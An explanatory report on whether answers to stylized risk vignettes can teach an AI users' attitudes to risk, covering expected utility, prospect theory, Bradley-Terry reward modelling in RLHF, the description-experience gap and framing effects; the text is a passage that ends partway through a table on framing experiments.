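# Can stated preferences about stylized risk vignettes guide value learning for AI?

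## What is a risk vignette, and how could an AI learn from the answers?

A stylized risk vignette is a short, invented choice between options with stated outcomes and probabilities. A typical example is a choice between $30 for certain and a 50% chance of $100, with nothing otherwise. Economists and psychologists have used such questions since at least the 1950s to measure risk attitude, meaning how much average gain a person will give up to avoid, or to obtain, a spread of outcomes. A stated preference is what people say they would choose when the answer has no consequence, whereas a revealed preference is what an observer infers from a choice whose consequences the chooser bears.

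The same questions interest people who build AI systems. Value learning means having an AI infer what people want from evidence such as choices, ratings or instructions, and much of what people want involves risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a report from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, describes two diners, Nate and Kate. Both think a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations is more than twice as good as a mediocre one that does, and both think they have about a 50% chance of getting a table there. Nate tries his luck, while Kate books the mediocre place. An AI assistant that knew only their ratings of the restaurants and the odds would make the same choice for both, and it would be wrong for one of them. Answers to a few vignettes might supply the missing information about their attitudes to risk, and such answers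 are cheap to collect and easy to turn into numbers.

### From an answer to a number

The gamble in the $30 vignette pays $50 on average, so a person who takes the $30 gives up $20 of average gain for certainty. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, handles this by separating an amount of money from its worth to the person. Each outcome x has a utility u(x). The chooser multiplies each utility by the probability of that outcome, adds up the results, and takes the option with the highest total:

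EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …

A common choice for the utility function is u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), or ln(x) when r = 1, where r measures risk aversion. When r = 0, utility equals money, and the person chooses the option with the highest average payoff. When r is positive, each additional dollar is worth less than the one before, so a large prize only partly makes up for the chance of getting nothing. A negative r describes someone who seeks risk.

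A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. For an even chance of $100 or nothing, and any r below 1, the formula gives a certainty equivalent of $100 × 0.5^(1/(1−r)). This is $50 for r = 0, $25 for r = 0.5, and $30 for an r of about 0.42. One answer to the opening vignette therefore places a person's r above about 0.42 if they take the $30, or below it if they gamble.

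More questions narrow the range. *Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (2019) formalises a procedure in which the experimenter offers a list of sure amounts against one fixed lottery. The person's certainty equivalent, the sure amount they value as much as the lottery, lies between the highest amount they reject and the lowest they accept. The experimenter then draws one question at random and pays out on it, a step that a pure vignette omits. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman gave 25 graduate students two rounds of seven sure amounts per gamble, with the amounts closer together in the second round. For an even chance of $100, the median certainty equivalent was $36, which corresponds to an r of about 0.32.

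In the function above, r describes both how much a person values extra money and how that person feels about chance. Clatterbuck and colleagues prefer to keep these apart, since Nate and Kate value the dinners identically and differ only in the weight they give to losing out. The distinction matters for an AI that has to do more than choose between lotteries, because a utility function that already includes caution is a poor guide to how much better one dinner is than another.

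### The ten-row price list

The best-known method for measuring r keeps the prizes fixed and varies their probabilities. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, the economists Holt and Laury (2002) gave 212 people ten choices between a safer Option A, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier Option B, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize is the same for both options and rises by 10 percentage points with each choice. The table lists the choices, with each option's expected utility for a person with r = 0.5, for whom u(x) = 2√x.

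| Row | Chance of the higher prize | Average payoff, A minus B | EU of A at r = 0.5 | EU of B at r = 0.5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | $1.17 | 2.56 | 0.96 | A |
| 2 | 0.2 | $0.83 | 2.59 | 1.29 | A |
| 3 | 0.3 | $0.50 | 2.62 | 1.62 | A |
| 4 | 0.4 | $0.16 | 2.65 | 1.95 | A |
| 5 | 0.5 | −$0.18 | 2.68 | 2.28 | A |
| 6 | 0.6 | −$0.51 | 2.71 | 2.61 | A |
| 7 | 0.7 | −$0.85 | 2.74 | 2.94 | B |
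| 8 | 0.8 | −$1.18 | 2.77 | 3.27 | B |
| 9 | 0.9 | −$1.52 | 2.80 | 3.60 | B |
| 10 | 1.0 | −$1.85 | 2.83 | 3.92 | B |

Someone who always chooses the higher average payoff takes A four times and then switches to B. The person with r = 0.5 takes A for two more rows, and in row 6 gives up 51 cents of average payoff for the narrower spread. The number of safe choices also gives a range for r. Six safe choices put r between 0.41 and 0.68, five between 0.15 and 0.41, and four between −0.15 and 0.15. At these small stakes, about a quarter of Holt and Laury's subjects fell into each of those three groups, and roughly two thirds made more than four safe choices.

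Economists still use the method. *Price risk aversion vs payoff risk aversion* (2025) uses the switching point as a proxy for risk aversion that converts directly into r. An AI could use the method too. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* describes a travel planner that asks a user to choose between an itinerary with a long layover (a 0.4 chance of 14 hours' travel, a 0.6 chance of 16) and one with a short layover (a 0.4 chance of 8 hours, a 0.6 chance of 20). Both average 15.2 hours, so the answer depends only on how the user feels about the spread. The planner would then adjust the options until the user switched to the other itinerary. The user's choices would presumably be hypothetical, whereas Holt and Laury played out one row for cash.

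### The same number at larger stakes

Suppose an AI agent has recorded r = 0.5 for its user, based on ten answers about prizes under $4. With this utility function, multiplying every payoff by the same factor multiplies every utility by a common factor, so it doesn't change which option the agent prefers. The agent therefore applies the same r to stakes about a hundred thousand times as large. If the user has an even chance of winning $400,000 in a lawsuit and otherwise gets nothing, the agent values the case at $100,000 and accepts any settlement above that.

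The width of the interval also matters. In a large German survey, Dohmen and colleagues asked people to imagine that they had won €100,000 and could invest some of it in an asset equally likely to double or halve in two years. An agent with r = 0.5 would invest the whole sum, while one with r = 0.68, the top of the range for the same six safe choices, would invest about €74,000.

The estimate of r depends partly on the person and partly on the utility function the analyst chooses. An alternative to the constant-r function is u(x) = −e^(−ax), where a fixed a means constant aversion to a spread of a given size in dollars. Holt and Laury show that a = 0.2 predicts five safe choices on the list above, which is close to the average they observed. If every prize is multiplied by twenty, it predicts nine, while the constant-r function predicts the same number as before. Both functions can fit a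 person's answers at low stakes. *A Non-Parametric Test of Risk Aversion* (2023) raises a related problem with what it calls the "gold standard" task. Some utility functions that are consistent with expected utility theory can produce any number of safe choices, and an analyst who rules them out by assuming a constant r raises the share of "risk averse" choices from 30% to almost 70%.

### Why expected utility does not describe people

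A deeper difficulty is that some very common choices fit no utility function of any shape. The economist Maurice Allais published the classic example in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million (bet A) to an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing (bet B). But when offered an 11% chance of $1 million (bet C) or a 10% chance of $5 million (bet D), most people take D. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to exceed 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires the reverse.

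Tversky and Kahneman attribute the problem to how people respond to probabilities. Moving from 0.99 to certainty affects people more than moving from 0.10 to 0.11. The 1992 version of their prospect theory changes expected utility in three ways.

The first change is that people value gains and losses from a starting point rather than their final wealth. The second is loss aversion, a steeper response to losses than to gains. In the students' median estimates, a gain of x has the value x^0.88 and an equal loss has the value −2.25 × x^0.88. The median student wanted an even chance of winning $202 to accept an even chance of losing $100. Later work has found multipliers smaller than 2.25. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists one pooled estimate of 1.31 from 17 studies of financial lotteries, and a 2024 meta-analysis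 by Brown and colleagues whose result lies between the earlier pooled estimates and 2.25.

The third change is probability weighting: people treat a stated chance as larger or smaller than it is. For a gamble with one prize, the value of the prize is multiplied by a weight w(p) in place of the probability p, where

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and the median γ for gains is 0.61. A 1% chance then has a weight of about 0.055, an even chance 0.42 and a 99% chance 0.91. The last hundredth before certainty counts about ten times as much as the hundredth between 0.10 and 0.11.

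The next table compares the students' median certainty equivalents for various chances of $100 with the figures that follow from the two theories. The expected utility column uses r = 0.32, the value that exactly fits the students' median for the even chance.

| Chance of $100 | Median answer | Expected utility, r = 0.32 | Prospect theory, median estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $14 | $1 | $10 |
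| 25% | $25 | $13 | $25 |
| 50% | $36 | $36 | $37 |
| 75% | $52 | $65 | $53 |
| 95% | $78 | $93 | $77 |

An AI that learned r = 0.32 from the middle row would sell the user's 5% chance for about a dollar, although the median student wanted $14 for it. It would also turn down an offer of $80 for the 95% chance, although the median student would have accepted. The same people are cautious about likely gains and risk-seeking about unlikely ones, and no single value of r can describe both.

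Prospect theory fits much better here, though partly because Tversky and Kahneman estimated its parameters from these same students, on prizes of no more than $400. For Allais's millions, the theory with the median estimates predicts that people will choose bet B over the sure million, but most people choose the sure million. The theory also doesn't specify how people classify outcomes as gains or losses. This depends on how the person pictures the problem, and Tversky and Kahneman note that no formal theory of that step exists.

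### From noisy answers to a trained model

People are also less tidy than either theory. In Holt and Laury's first round, 28 of the 212 subjects crossed over to Option B and later went back to A, which no value of r allows. A learner therefore needs a model in which liking A better makes the answer "A" likely and not certain. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Every option has a score s, and the chance that a person prefers A to B is a logistic function of the difference in scores:

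P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Equal scores give an even chance. A gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

For a vignette, the scores can be expected utilities. At r = 0.5, the sure $30 scores 10.95 and the even chance of $100 scores 10, so the model predicts that a person with this r takes the $30 about 72% of the time. To learn from people's answers, the machine reverses the calculation and searches for the r and the amount of noise that make those answers most probable. Economists have long done the same. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the Bradley–Terry formula is their binary logit choice model.

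The formula does not require lotteries or an r. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the options are pieces of text and a neural network supplies the scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect a preference dataset and use it to train a reward model. The dataset is usually a long list of prompts, each with one response that a human rater preferred and one that the rater rejected. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model towards responses that score highly. RLHF made the first ChatGPT possible, and it is now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks with checkable results.

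Developers usually make the reward model from a language model by replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that produces a single number, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. Training then adjusts the model to raise the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to the raters' choices. The pairs that the model scores as nearly equal, or in the wrong order, change it most.

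The result is a ranking device. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, because only differences in score affect the formula. The ratings are also weaker evidence than the word "data" suggests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts them with the labels in a mathematical dataset, because raters judge under instructions and time pressure, reasonable raters may disagree, and raters may prefer a confident wrong answer. A rater who compares cautious advice with bold advice is in effect answering a vignette, often without any stated probabilities, and bears none of the consequences.

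### What has to be true for the answer to carry over

An answer about $30 can guide an AI's decision only if several assumptions hold.

1. The person has a preference to report. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, find this premise as early as Aristotle's *Topics*, and trace a further one, that any preference can become a number, from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Bentham to present-day reward models. They also cite behavioural economists who doubt that preferences exist at all. The alternative is a constructed preference, which a person puts together while answering, out of whatever the question makes salient.

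2. The wording does not create the preference. Both expected utility theory and the Bradley–Terry model attach a score to the option itself, so two descriptions of the same option ought to get the same answer.

3. The answer matches what the person would do with something at stake. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, connects AI training to a long literature on the gap between what people say they prefer and what they do, and Holt and Laury found that their subjects grew much more cautious once large prizes were real.

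4. People treat stated chances like lived ones. A vignette contains the figure "5%", but a traveller usually learns about delays by missing connections.

5. The attitude carries across domains and stakes. Someone who cuts it fine at the airport may be very careful with a pension, and the r in the lawsuit example came from a list with a top prize of $3.85.

6. The person wants the AI to share the attitude. Kate may book the mediocre restaurant every time and still prefer an assistant that is bolder than she is.

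## Do people choose alike when risks are described and when they are experienced?

Since the early 2000s, psychologists have compared how people choose when the chances in a gamble are stated and when they learn the chances of the same gamble from experience. The choices often differ, a pattern called the description-experience gap. An AI that learned someone's attitude to risk from vignettes could therefore misjudge how that person acts on risks they know first-hand, even if they answered every vignette sincerely.

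### Reading the odds and drawing from the options

In a description experiment, people read the outcomes and probabilities of each option and then choose an option, as in any risk vignette. A common choice is between 3 points for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of 4 points and a 20% chance of nothing.

In the sampling version, people see two unlabelled buttons and know nothing about the options behind them. Clicking a button draws an outcome at random from its option. One button might show 3, 3, 3 and the other 4, 4, 0, 4. These draws are free and pay nothing. People click as often as they like, in any order, and then pick one button for a single draw that counts.

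In the feedback version, people choose between the buttons repeatedly, perhaps hundreds of times, and every click earns or loses whatever comes up. Trying one button means giving up what the other would have paid, so someone who has a bad start with an option may abandon it before learning much. Some experimenters avoid this problem by also showing what the other button would have paid. Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information Asymmetry in Decision from Description Versus Decision from Experience*, warn against confusing the feedback version with the sampling one.

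### The first experiments

Barron and Erev (2003), in *Small feedback-based decisions and their limited correspondence to description-based decisions*, had people choose repeatedly with feedback. Averaged over 48 people and 400 rounds, 63% chose an 80% chance of 4 over a certain 3, according to Blavatskyy's (2003) *Note* on their paper. When Kahneman and Tversky (1979) described the same choice to people, only 20% took the gamble.

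Either the experience or the repetition could have caused the difference. To find out which, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, used the sampling version, which ends in a single choice. They gave six gambles, with points worth two cents each, to 100 students at the Technion in Haifa. Half the students read the odds and half drew samples. Each student faced three of the gambles, so each percentage is based on only 25 people.

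The table shows how many people chose the option with the higher average payoff. The last column has Barron and Erev's results for the same gambles.

| Higher average payoff | Lower average payoff | Described | Sampled | Repeated, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 for certain | 36% | 88% | 63% |
| 20% chance of 4 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 44% | 51% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% | 40% |
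| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% | 60% |
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 for certain | 48% | 20% | 28% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 | 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% | 30% |

In all six gambles, the samplers chose as if they gave the unlikely outcome less weight than the readers did. Offered a sure loss of 3 or a 10% chance of losing 32, 36% of readers gambled, compared with 72% of samplers. The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant for every gamble except the one in the second row. The samplers' choices closely resembled those in the feedback version (correlation of 0.93 across the six gambles), which suggests that the difference came from experience rather than repetition.

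Blavatskyy points out that a very simple rule, choosing the option more likely to pay more in any one round, predicts the majority choice in Barron and Erev's gambles. A certain 3 pays more than a 10% chance of 32 in nine rounds out of ten, so someone following the rule takes the 3, however much the other option would pay in the tenth.

### How large is the gap?

Later experiments found a smaller gap on average. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, pooled raw data from 80 sets that used the sampling version. These contain 45,239 choices from experience by 4,400 people and 31,353 choices from description by 2,208 people. In the data sets that allowed a direct comparison, people acted as if rare outcomes mattered more when they read about them than when they experienced them, by an average of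 9.7 percentage points. The gap was 13.4 points when measured by the share of choices that prospect theory predicts correctly with its usual parameters.

The size of the gap varied greatly with the type of problem. When people chose between a gamble and a sure amount, the gap was about 20 points, and it grew as the rare outcome became rarer. When both options were gambles, it almost disappeared on the first measure and shrank on the second. Two studies supplied more than half of the choices between two gambles, so this result depends heavily on them. Paying people according to their choices made no detectable difference to the gap.

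The gap between choices about described and experienced risks is large for questions that set a sure amount against a gamble, such as those Tversky and Kahneman used to find certainty equivalents. Holt and Laury's price list mostly compares one gamble with another, so answers to it may carry over to experienced risks somewhat better, although this is an extrapolation from other gambles.

### Outcomes that never turn up

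The simplest explanation for the gap is that samplers and readers have different information. In the experiment by Hertwig and colleagues, the median student drew about seven times from each option. If an option pays 32 points with a 10% chance, the probability that seven draws all miss the prize is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

About 48% of people who draw seven times never learn that the prize exists. Another 37% see it once, and 15% see it more than once. The observed frequency still averages 10% across everyone, but each person sees the prize either too rarely or too often, because even one success in seven draws is 14%.

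In the experiment, 18 of the 25 students who faced this gamble never drew the prize of 32. Students who drew it less often than its probability implied were less likely to choose the gamble. One of these 19 students chose it, compared with four of the other six.

The chance of missing a rare outcome falls slowly as people make more draws. It takes 29 draws to bring that chance below 5% for an outcome with a 10% probability, and 119 draws for one with a 2.5% probability. Wulff and colleagues found that people made a median total of 20 draws across both options, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible outcome.

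Outside the laboratory, people can be much more likely to have never encountered a rare outcome. Hertwig and colleagues give the example of a childhood vaccine that causes seizures in about 1 child in 14,000. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure. The doctor and a worried parent may know the same statistic and still disagree, because the doctor also remembers 1,000 vaccinations without a seizure.

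Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that missing information explains almost everything in the 2004 results. When they applied prospect theory to the students' data, it correctly predicted 27% of the samplers' choices from the true probabilities and 69% from the frequencies each student had seen, slightly more than the 63% it predicted for the readers. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students, whose estimates of the probabilities closely followed the frequencies they had observed (median correlation 0.97). On this view, people treat the odds in much the same way in both conditions, but the odds samplers see differ from those described to readers.

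However, a gap between described and experienced choices often remains when the information matches. Wulff and colleagues picked out 3,681 choices in which the frequencies a person had seen were within a tenth of the true probabilities (9% to 11% for a true 10%, for example). The gap remained across these choices, and in five of the six problems that had enough of them to examine separately. Experiments designed to reduce or remove sampling error also found gaps, of 3.5 to 26 points, though some of them also changed other things, such as who decided when the sampling stopped.

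### Recency, memory and unknown odds

One possible explanation for the remainder is recency, the tendency to give more weight to the latest draws. A rare outcome is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so recency would reduce its influence even in a large sample. Hertwig and colleagues split each student's draws into halves and found that the second half predicted 75% of final choices and the first half 59%.

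In the larger data set, however, Wulff and colleagues found recency only when people decided for themselves when to stop drawing. It vanished when the experimenter fixed the number of draws, although those samples were usually longer and should have strained people's memories more. The way people decide to stop may explain this. Someone who stops as soon as one option looks good enough will tend to end on draws that favour it, and those draws will then "predict" the choice. Wulff and colleagues showed that two such stopping rules can produce the pattern, but they regard the explanation as unsettled.

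Memory can also have the opposite effect, leading people to give extreme outcomes too much weight. Madan, Ludvig and Spetch (2016), in *The role of memory in distinguishing risky decisions from experience and description*, tested 256 students on gambles without rare outcomes. The students chose between gaining 20 points for certain and an even chance of gaining 40 or nothing, and between losing 20 points for certain and an even chance of losing 40 or nothing. Each student made these choices both from written odds and by repeatedly clicking on pictures of doors, with feedback. They gambled 8.7 percentage points more often on losses than on gains when the odds were written, but 9.7 percentage points more often on gains than on losses when they clicked on doors.

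Madan and colleagues then asked people for the first outcome that came to mind for each door. More people named the 40 than the equally likely zero. Those who named the winning 40 had gambled on gains 37 percentage points more often than those who named zero, and those who named the losing 40 had gambled on losses 29 percentage points less often. These memories still predicted experienced choices after the researchers controlled for each person's described choices, but they did not predict described choices after controlling for experienced ones. Memory therefore seems to affect experienced choices in a way that it does not affect described ones.

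In the same experiment, people who gambled more from written odds also gambled more at the doors. The correlation was 0.51, compared with nearly 0.7 between a person's choices in different blocks of the same kind. Answers to vignettes can therefore help rank people by boldness, even when they don't accurately predict how bold each person will be.

Finally, samplers can't be sure of the odds even after many draws, and many people avoid gambles with unknown odds, a tendency economists call ambiguity aversion. It would make experienced gambles less attractive whether the rare outcome was good or bad.

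### Separating the causes

Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, tested these explanations in one experiment at the University of Nottingham. They represented each gamble as a deck of cards in two colours, with a prize attached to each colour, and randomly assigned 198 people to five conditions:

- People read the percentage of each colour.
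- People drew all 40 cards, knew that they had seen the whole deck, and had a record of the draws on screen.
- The same, without the record. Comparing this with the previous condition tests memory.
- The same as the second condition, except that nobody told people they had seen the whole deck. This tests ambiguity.
- The same as the fourth condition, but with only 18 cards. This tests sampling error.

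Across the experienced conditions, people were 9.35 percentage points less likely than the readers to act as if they gave rare outcomes extra weight, which is very close to the average in the meta-analysis. Drawing the rare colour less often than its true share was the only separate cause that had a significant effect by itself. But with about 40 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed modest effects of memory or ambiguity.

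Cubitt and colleagues also estimated how much weight people gave each chance when choosing, using a version of the probability weighting described in the previous section. The table gives some of the median weights. If a person took chances at face value, each weight would equal the chance itself.

| Chance of winning £16 | Percentages stated | All 40 cards, with record | All 40 cards, no record | 18 cards, rare colour under-represented |
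|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 9.6% | 4.1% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 14.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% |

Like the people who read descriptions, those who saw the full deck and its record gave small chances too much weight, but their median weights were lower. Cubitt and colleagues conclude that people generally overweight rare events even when they learn about them from experience, and that small samples hide this. The table supports this conclusion best where the record stayed on screen. Without the record on screen, the weights for 2.5% and 10% did not differ reliably from the true chances, and the weight for 2.5% was significantly lower than among people who read descriptions. Memory, or people's distrust of their own memory, probably plays some part.

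Other researchers disagree about what gap remains after accounting for sampling error. Wulff and colleagues list 12 analyses in which people underweighted experienced rare events, 14 in which they overweighted them, and a few that fit neither pattern. Tiede, Gaissmaier and Pachur (2025), in *Is There a Description–Experience Gap in Choices*, cite two studies in which overweighting was stronger in experience than in description. These findings may not extend beyond personal gambles. A Nottingham doctoral thesis, *The description-experience gap in individual and social decisions under risk and uncertainty*, reports a reversed gap in social decisions, where sampling error has no effect.

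### Losses

Most of this research concerns probabilities, but loss aversion may also depend on how people learn about a gamble. A typical test offers an even chance of winning 12 or losing 10, with the option of declining. In their 2024 poster *Is there a Description-Experience Gap in Loss Aversion?*, Busch and Pachur re-analysed six data sets that included such gambles. They found that loss aversion differed slightly between described and experienced gambles (a standardised difference of 0.14), but they had too little data to say that the difference was real.

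In 2025 they presented a meta-analysis under almost the same title, with more than 430 people in each condition. This time they reported evidence suggesting that loss aversion is higher in experience than in description. Their summary does not give the size of the difference, so the newer result may reflect a small effect that the earlier analysis could not establish. Seidler (2026), in *Loss Aversion in Choices Versus Valuations from Experience*, cites older studies in which loss aversion instead looked weaker in experience. An AI developer could not yet justify adjusting a vignette-based estimate of loss aversion in either direction.

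### Which choice shows the person's preference?

An AI system may have good probability estimates from thousands of cases, while each person it serves has lived through only a few. Suppose that 100 travellers with identical attitudes to risk each book the same tight connection seven times, with a one in ten chance of missing it each time. About 48 will never have missed it, and 15 will have missed it more than once. If the unlucky ones start booking later flights, an AI that infers risk attitudes from bookings will wrongly conclude that they are more cautious by temperament than the others.

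The best argument for trusting the described choice is that people choosing from experience may not know about the risk. A traveller who keeps booking a connection they have never missed hasn't accepted a 10% risk of missing it, because they don't know about that risk. If they are told the figure and asked again, their answer will be about the actual risk. For very rare harms, there may be no alternative to describing the risk. If a million users of an AI system each faced a 1-in-14,000 risk, about 71 of them would suffer the harm, but almost nobody would have experienced it beforehand.

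One argument for relying on experienced choices is that people give small chances too much weight when they read them as percentages. In the Nottingham experiment, a stated 5% chance counted as if it were about 12%. Erev (2024), in *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems*, writes that descriptions at first make people oversensitive to rare outcomes, and that feedback then leads most of them to act as if "it won't happen to me". A traveller might tell an assistant to avoid all tight connections, and then overrule it after a few dull layovers. Experience can also improve decisions when the sample is fair. In the problems where Wulff and colleagues matched the frequencies to the true odds, people chose the better-paying option in 69% of experienced choices and 63% of described ones. A real traveller also learns what a night in an airport is like, which experiments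 with points leave out.

In *The Exploring Mind*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development calls description and experience "powerful but imperfect teachers of risk". When the two lead people to different choices, which choice an AI should follow depends on why they differ. If people missed an outcome when learning from experience, the AI has more reason to follow the described choice, because the experienced one rests on a mistake about the facts. If people have the same information in both cases and still choose differently, there is no obvious reason to favor either choice, and it is doubtful that either reveals a settled attitude to risk.

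Many real decisions also mix described and experienced options. For example, a traveller may compare their usual route with one that an assistant suggests. Tiede and colleagues ran two experiments on such choices. People weighted outcomes and probabilities differently when both options were described than when both were experienced. But when one option was described and the other experienced, they weighted outcomes and probabilities the same way for both. An assistant that suggests a safer route may therefore not need to correct for a difference in how its user weighs the two routes. It would still have to tell a traveller who has never missed the usual connection that the connection fails one time in ten.

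## How much does the wording of a vignette change the answer?

An assistant can tell a traveller that a connection fails one time in ten or that it works nine times in ten. The odds are the same, but people may choose differently depending on the wording, which is called a framing effect. Neither expected utility theory nor the Bradley–Terry model allows for framing effects.

### The disease problem

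In the most famous example, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to choose between two programmes for fighting a hypothetical disease that would otherwise kill 600 people in the United States. One group read the programmes' outcomes described as lives saved, and another read them described as deaths.

| Wording | Sure programme | Gamble | Chose the sure programme |
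|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody | 72% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die | 22% |

In both versions, the sure programme leaves 200 people alive and 400 dead, and the gamble saves 200 people on average. Yet the share choosing the sure programme differed by 50 percentage points between the two versions. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. A learner that treated the answers as true preferences would infer that most of the first group avoided risk and most of the second group sought it.

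Prospect theory explains the reversal as a change in the point from which people count. The word "saved" encourages readers to start from 600 deaths and treat survivors as gains, while "die" encourages them to start from no deaths and treat each death as a loss. In both cases, each additional life counts for slightly less than the one before. Under the value function from the 1992 estimates, saving 200 people is worth 200^0.88, or about 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 93, so the sure programme scores higher. For deaths, the sure programme scores about −195 and the gamble about −186, so the gamble scores higher. Loss aversion multiplies both negative scores by the same number, so it doesn't affect the choice. The estimates come from choices about money, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism. As Tversky and Kahneman note, probability weighting makes a two-thirds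 chance of 600 deaths seem even less bad.

### How large is the effect elsewhere?

Later studies confirm the effect but usually find a smaller one. Many report it as d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Kühberger (2023) collects the main estimates in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of more than 100 studies and about 30,000 people found an average d of 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger extended it in 2018 and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish mainly significant results. Their estimate was 0.52, with a range from 0.16 to 0.91 across kinds of task. Such corrections normally lower an estimate, and Kühberger takes the rise as a sign that publication bias has not inflated this one.

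The Many Labs project, in which laboratories ran the same experiments and counted every result, found an effect of d = 0.60. A survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found an effect of h = 0.61, where h is a similar scale for differences between percentages. The original effect was about h = 1.05.

A 1999 meta-analysis of problems like the original found that 63% of people chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss. In 2022, DeKay and colleagues varied the subject (human lives, money, animals or crops), the amounts at stake and the probabilities, and found an average effect of about 26 percentage points. The typical effect is therefore about half the size of the original one, but it also occurs in problems that aren't about epidemics.

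A gap of 22 points between two randomly assigned groups means that the wording determined the answer of at least 22% of people. The rest may have chosen the same option either way. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that gave the same people both versions. Most people chose the sure programme under both wordings, 71% when the outcomes were described as lives saved and 55% when they were described as deaths, and about 20% of people showed the framing effect. These figures cover only the 53% of participants who passed a hard comprehension question, and people who see both versions may try to be consistent.

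Wording effects vary more outside risky choice. Piñon and Gambara, in *A meta-analytic review of framming effect*, found a d of 0.44 for risky choices but 0.26 when the wording described a single attribute, such as meat that is "80% lean" or "20% fat". For moral judgments, McDonald and colleagues (2021) pooled 109 articles and found an effect of 0.50, which fell to 0.22 after correction for publication bias. A meta-analysis of food studies, cited by Kühberger, found a large effect on attitudes (0.82) and almost none on intentions (0.05). *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity* found that describing a bonus as something workers can lose raises productivity by 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments but by 0.02 in field experiments. These tasks differ from risk vignettes, but the results suggest that wording may affect opinions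 more than conduct.

It is unclear whether the effect survives when people learn the risks from experience. Kühberger (2021), in *Risky choice framing by experience*, reviews three studies in which people sampled the outcomes of the two disease programmes. The effect shrank in two studies and reversed in the third. Participants repeatedly drew summaries such as "200 people saved", as if the same epidemic kept recurring, which Kühberger argues changes the problem.

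### Does "200 will be saved" mean at least 200?

The original problem describes the gamble fully but the sure programme only in part. Readers learn that 200 people will be saved but have to work out what happens to the other 400. The psychologist David Mandel argued that many readers take "200" to mean "at least 200", and "400 will die" to mean "at least 400 will die". If so, the sure programme saves at least 200 people in the first version and at most 200 in the second, so it is sensible to prefer it in the first.

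Mandel tested the effect of wording by adding "exactly" to the vignette. Under the original wording, 58% chose the sure programme when outcomes were described as lives saved, and 26% when they were described as deaths. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but each group had only about 38 people, and the reduction was not statistically significant. In another experiment, Mandel found the framing effect only among people who read the number as a minimum.

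In *Exactly*, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the test with about 98 people per group and still found a strong effect. They also report classroom results from 250 people who read the "exactly" wording: 63% chose the sure programme when outcomes were described as lives saved, compared with 25% when they were described as deaths. McKenzie and colleagues also object that similar effects occur with gambles for money, where hardly anyone would read a sure amount as a minimum.

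Other researchers changed how much of each option they described. In 1995, Kühberger described the sure option in full ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), and the effect disappeared. Kühberger and Tanner (2010) instead removed parts of the gamble. They gave 558 people four environmental problems, such as a disease threatening 12 species of fish. Zhou, Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China (*Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, 2021). The table shows how many people chose the gamble.

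| What people read about the gamble | 2010, saved | 2010, lost | Zhou and colleagues, saved | Zhou and colleagues, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes | 30% | 61% | 44% | 65% |
| Only the chance that all are saved, or all lost | 52% | 48% | 57% | 54% |
| Only the chance that none are saved, or none lost | 23% | 78% | 31% | 76% |

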